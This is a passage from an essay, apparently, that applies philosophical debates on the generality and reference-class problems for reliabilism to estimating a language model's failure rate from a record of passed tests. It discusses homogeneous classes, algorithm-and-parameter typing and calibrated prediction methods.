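Philosophers have worked through a very similar problem in debating when beliefs are justified. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process that is. Their example is Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is a maple nearby.

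The events in Smith's eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate of their own. Only a type of process can have one, and these events belong to many types. Smith formed a belief by sight and judged a tree by the shape of its leaves, and people are usually right when they do either. Smith also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane, and people are usually wrong when they do that. The generality problem is how to say which type's reliability counts.

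Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the type, because choosing it case by case explains nothing. They compare choosing case by case to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding what makes a horse suitable after seeing which one won. A developer who chooses the description of M after seeing which prompts went well makes the same mistake.

They reject several rules. One is to use the natural kind that the process belongs to, but Smith's process is at once electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual. Another is to use the type that is actually at work in the mind. They answer that a pot of water boiling at sea level fits three physically real descriptions: boiling water at that pressure, boiling water at any pressure, and boiling a liquid.

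A rule of maximum specificity picks out one type by grouping only processes that share every feature that helped cause the belief. Suppose Smith and Jones both notice the tiny notches that only elm leaves have. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones divides the number of notches by six, gets nine, and believes that nine is the magic number for elms. Because only an elm would produce that input, Jones's numerology is perfectly reliable under this rule.

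Applied to a network, this rule would put almost every new run in its own class. The numerology example also shows that a perfect record in such a narrow class is little evidence of how well the same procedure works on slightly different inputs.

Durán's *Beyond Transparency* applies reliabilism to algorithms, as an alternative to justifying their outputs by revealing their internal workings. Applying reliabilism to a language model also requires deciding which of its runs to group together.

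### Dividing a class until no further division matters

In 2004 James Beebe proposed a rule that uses statistics to choose the type. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, set it out in two steps:

1. Consider only types whose members solve the same information-processing problem, with the same algorithm, in systems that have the same basic cognitive capacities. This requires sameness at Marr's computational and algorithmic levels but not at the level of implementation.
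2. Divide such a type by any feature that changes the probability of a true belief, and continue until no further division changes it. The resulting class is statistically homogeneous. The right type is the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case.

For Smith, the distance to the tree and the amount of light affect the chance of being right, so they help define the type. The day of the week doesn't, so the rule leaves it out.

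Beebe's rule gives a sensible answer for the 3,000 tests. Provided that no other division matters, the developer should use the class of 30 if runs with the backup head have a different failure rate, and the class of 3,000 if they don't. But it is hard to find out whether the failure rate differs.

Dutant and Olsson also prove that the rule, as Beebe stated it, fails. Suppose a process produces 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. Separating the true beliefs from the false gives one class with a success rate of 100 percent and another with a rate of 0, so the original class wasn't homogeneous. The same division works on any mixed class. The only homogeneous classes are therefore those whose beliefs are practically all true or practically all false, and every true belief that the rule can classify counts as reliably formed, even if it came from wishful thinking.

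Ignoring small differences doesn't help, because the success rate of a mixed class is always at least 50 percentage points away from at least one of 0 and 100. Dutant and Olsson trace the mistake to a condition that Beebe left out when he borrowed the idea of homogeneity from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Salmon allowed only divisions made without referring to the outcome. When drawing colored balls from an urn, we may separate the draws made with the left hand, but not the draws that produced a red ball. Likewise, a developer may separate prompts over 4,000 tokens, but not prompts that the model gets wrong.

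### Whether anyone can check that a class is homogeneous

Salmon's condition lets a developer define the classes without knowing the outcomes. But to learn whether a division matters, the developer needs outcomes from both sides of it or some other reason to think it matters.

The test record can hide differences in failure rate here. Because the model passed all 3,000 tests, any way of dividing them in two gives groups with no failures. The whole set therefore looks homogeneous, and Beebe's rule gives the bound of 0.1 percent. But if the backup head failed 5 percent of the time, it would still have a 21 percent chance of passing 30 tests in a row.

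Beebe requires that no relevant division exists, which is stronger than requiring that nobody has found one. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) considers a similar requirement that covers every possible way of dividing the data, and concludes that nobody can verify it with finite data and computation.

*Objective Homogeneity Relativized* reports that Salmon also considered the doubt that no class is homogeneous except in the trivial cases where a universal law covers all its members. This doubt is especially serious for a network that always gives the same output for the same input. Dividing the doubling network's inputs at 1,000 gives one class where it is always right and another where it is always wrong, without mentioning the outcome. When a question also has a fixed right answer, a detailed enough description of the inputs can always separate successes from failures.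 To find a homogeneous class, the developer would need to know exactly where the model fails, which is what they were trying to predict.

Dutant and Olsson have a further objection to the corrected rule, but it matters less for prediction. Suppose Smith calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. This is a bad method, but it usually gives the right answer near maples. Being near maples changes the probability of success, and we can describe that condition without mentioning whether Smith was right. The rule therefore places his belief in a reliable class, although the belief isn't justified. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, also notes that Beebe's approach gives implausible verdicts in various cases.

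A developer who wants to predict answers can accept such a verdict. If a model calls every contract enforceable, and 99 percent of its users' contracts are, it will be right 99 percent of the time. Its poor method matters to the prediction only if the contracts change. Dutant and Olsson say Salmon's approach makes sense for estimating the probability of a single event. They object only to using that probability to decide whether a belief is justified.

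### Algorithm and parameters

Lyons (2019), in *Algorithm and Parameters*, proposes a rule that depends less on outcomes. Two processes are of the same type if they use the same complete algorithm and every parameter that affects them has the same value. For example, looking up a product in a table, adding a number repeatedly and multiplying digit by digit are three different algorithms for multiplication.

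A parameter is a general psychological variable that affects processing across a wide range of inputs, such as how attention is divided or how much contrast an image has. Lyons includes parameters because the same algorithm can be reliable on some inputs and unreliable on others. For example, someone may use the same visual algorithm in bright and dim light, but the inputs are worse in dim light.

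A variable can be a parameter without affecting accuracy. Multiplying by repeated addition takes longer with larger numbers, so their size is a parameter even though the answers are still right. With a lookup table, size doesn't affect the time taken. We can therefore identify parameters by observing the process, without knowing which answers are correct. A developer could do the same with prompts whose answers nobody has graded. Prompt length would be a parameter, because it affects how attention is divided.

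The algorithm half of the rule is harder to apply to a network. Lyons defines a complete description of an algorithm as one that breaks each step into smaller steps until the hardware can perform every step directly. In a standard transformer, those steps are the same kinds of multiplication and addition in every run, and only the numbers differ. Under a literal reading, the model's successes and failures would therefore share one algorithm, and only the parameters could distinguish them.

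We could stop at a coarser description, but we need a reason to stop there. Lyons gets one from cognitive psychology. Psychologists have evidence that people recognize faces by a different process than they use for other objects, but nobody thinks recognizing ukuleles and recognizing candles are different processes. Interpretability researchers don't yet have an agreed classification of this kind.

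The parameters can also make classes too narrow. If length is a parameter, a prompt of 4,000 tokens and one of 4,001 fall into different classes. The developer would have to group lengths into bands to have enough tests in each, and wider bands are more likely to combine lengths with different failure rates.

Lyons treats classifying environments as a separate problem. A process might give mostly true beliefs beside some rocks but not a few feet away, so we would have to decide how large an area to consider. The developer has this problem too. The risk in the 3,000-test example depends on how often users' prompts activate the backup head, and even a perfect classification of the network's processes would not reveal how often that happens.

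### Choosing a prediction method instead of a true class

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a choice of which facts about a situation to consider and a rule for turning those facts into a number.

Höltgen's example is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer. They had presumably looked up the rate among women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors might have used a different category and given a different number, and neither number would be a property of Jolie herself.

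We can still judge a method by whether it is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to a set of events add up to the number that occur. A forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days is calibrated on those days if it rains on 60 of them. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets, so Höltgen recommends choosing a method that is likely to be calibrated on the sets we care about.

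Suppose a longer record shows that the model never fails with the usual head and fails 8 percent of the time with the backup head. A coarse method ignores the heads and predicts the average failure rate in testing, 0.08 percent, for every prompt. A fine method predicts 0 or 8 percent, depending on the head. For 10,000 new prompts, they give these totals:

| Runs with the backup head | Actual failures | Coarse prediction | Fine prediction |
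|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (same mix as the tests) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5,000 (half of the prompts) | 400 | 8 | 400 |

Both methods are calibrated on prompts with the same mix as the tests, but only the fine method is calibrated on the other mix. The developer can choose between them without deciding which class a prompt really belongs to.

The developer still has to predict which method will be calibrated on prompts that nobody has seen. Höltgen proves that past calibration is good evidence about future calibration when the past cases are a fair sample of the same population. For example, if a method's predictions are too high by an average of 20 percentage points across a population, at most about 0.4 percent of samples of 500 would show an average excess below 5 points. Höltgen notes that this doesn't prove that induction works, and that we need some reason to believe the sample is unbiased. The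 developer therefore needs a reason to think that the tests resemble the prompts users will send.

Calibration isn't enough for choosing a method either. In the second row of the table, a method that predicted a 4 percent failure rate for every prompt would also give the correct total of 400 failures. But the fine method shows which prompts to worry about, so the developer could send the 5,000 prompts that use the backup head to a human reviewer, and no wrong answer would go unreviewed.

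Calibration also helps less when someone has only a few high-stakes decisions to make, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. Errors have little chance to average out over so few cases, and Höltgen suggests that it may be sensible to be more risk-averse. In the original example, a cautious developer would plan for a failure rate as high as 9.5 percent on such a prompt until the backup head had passed more tests. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 passes with that head alone.
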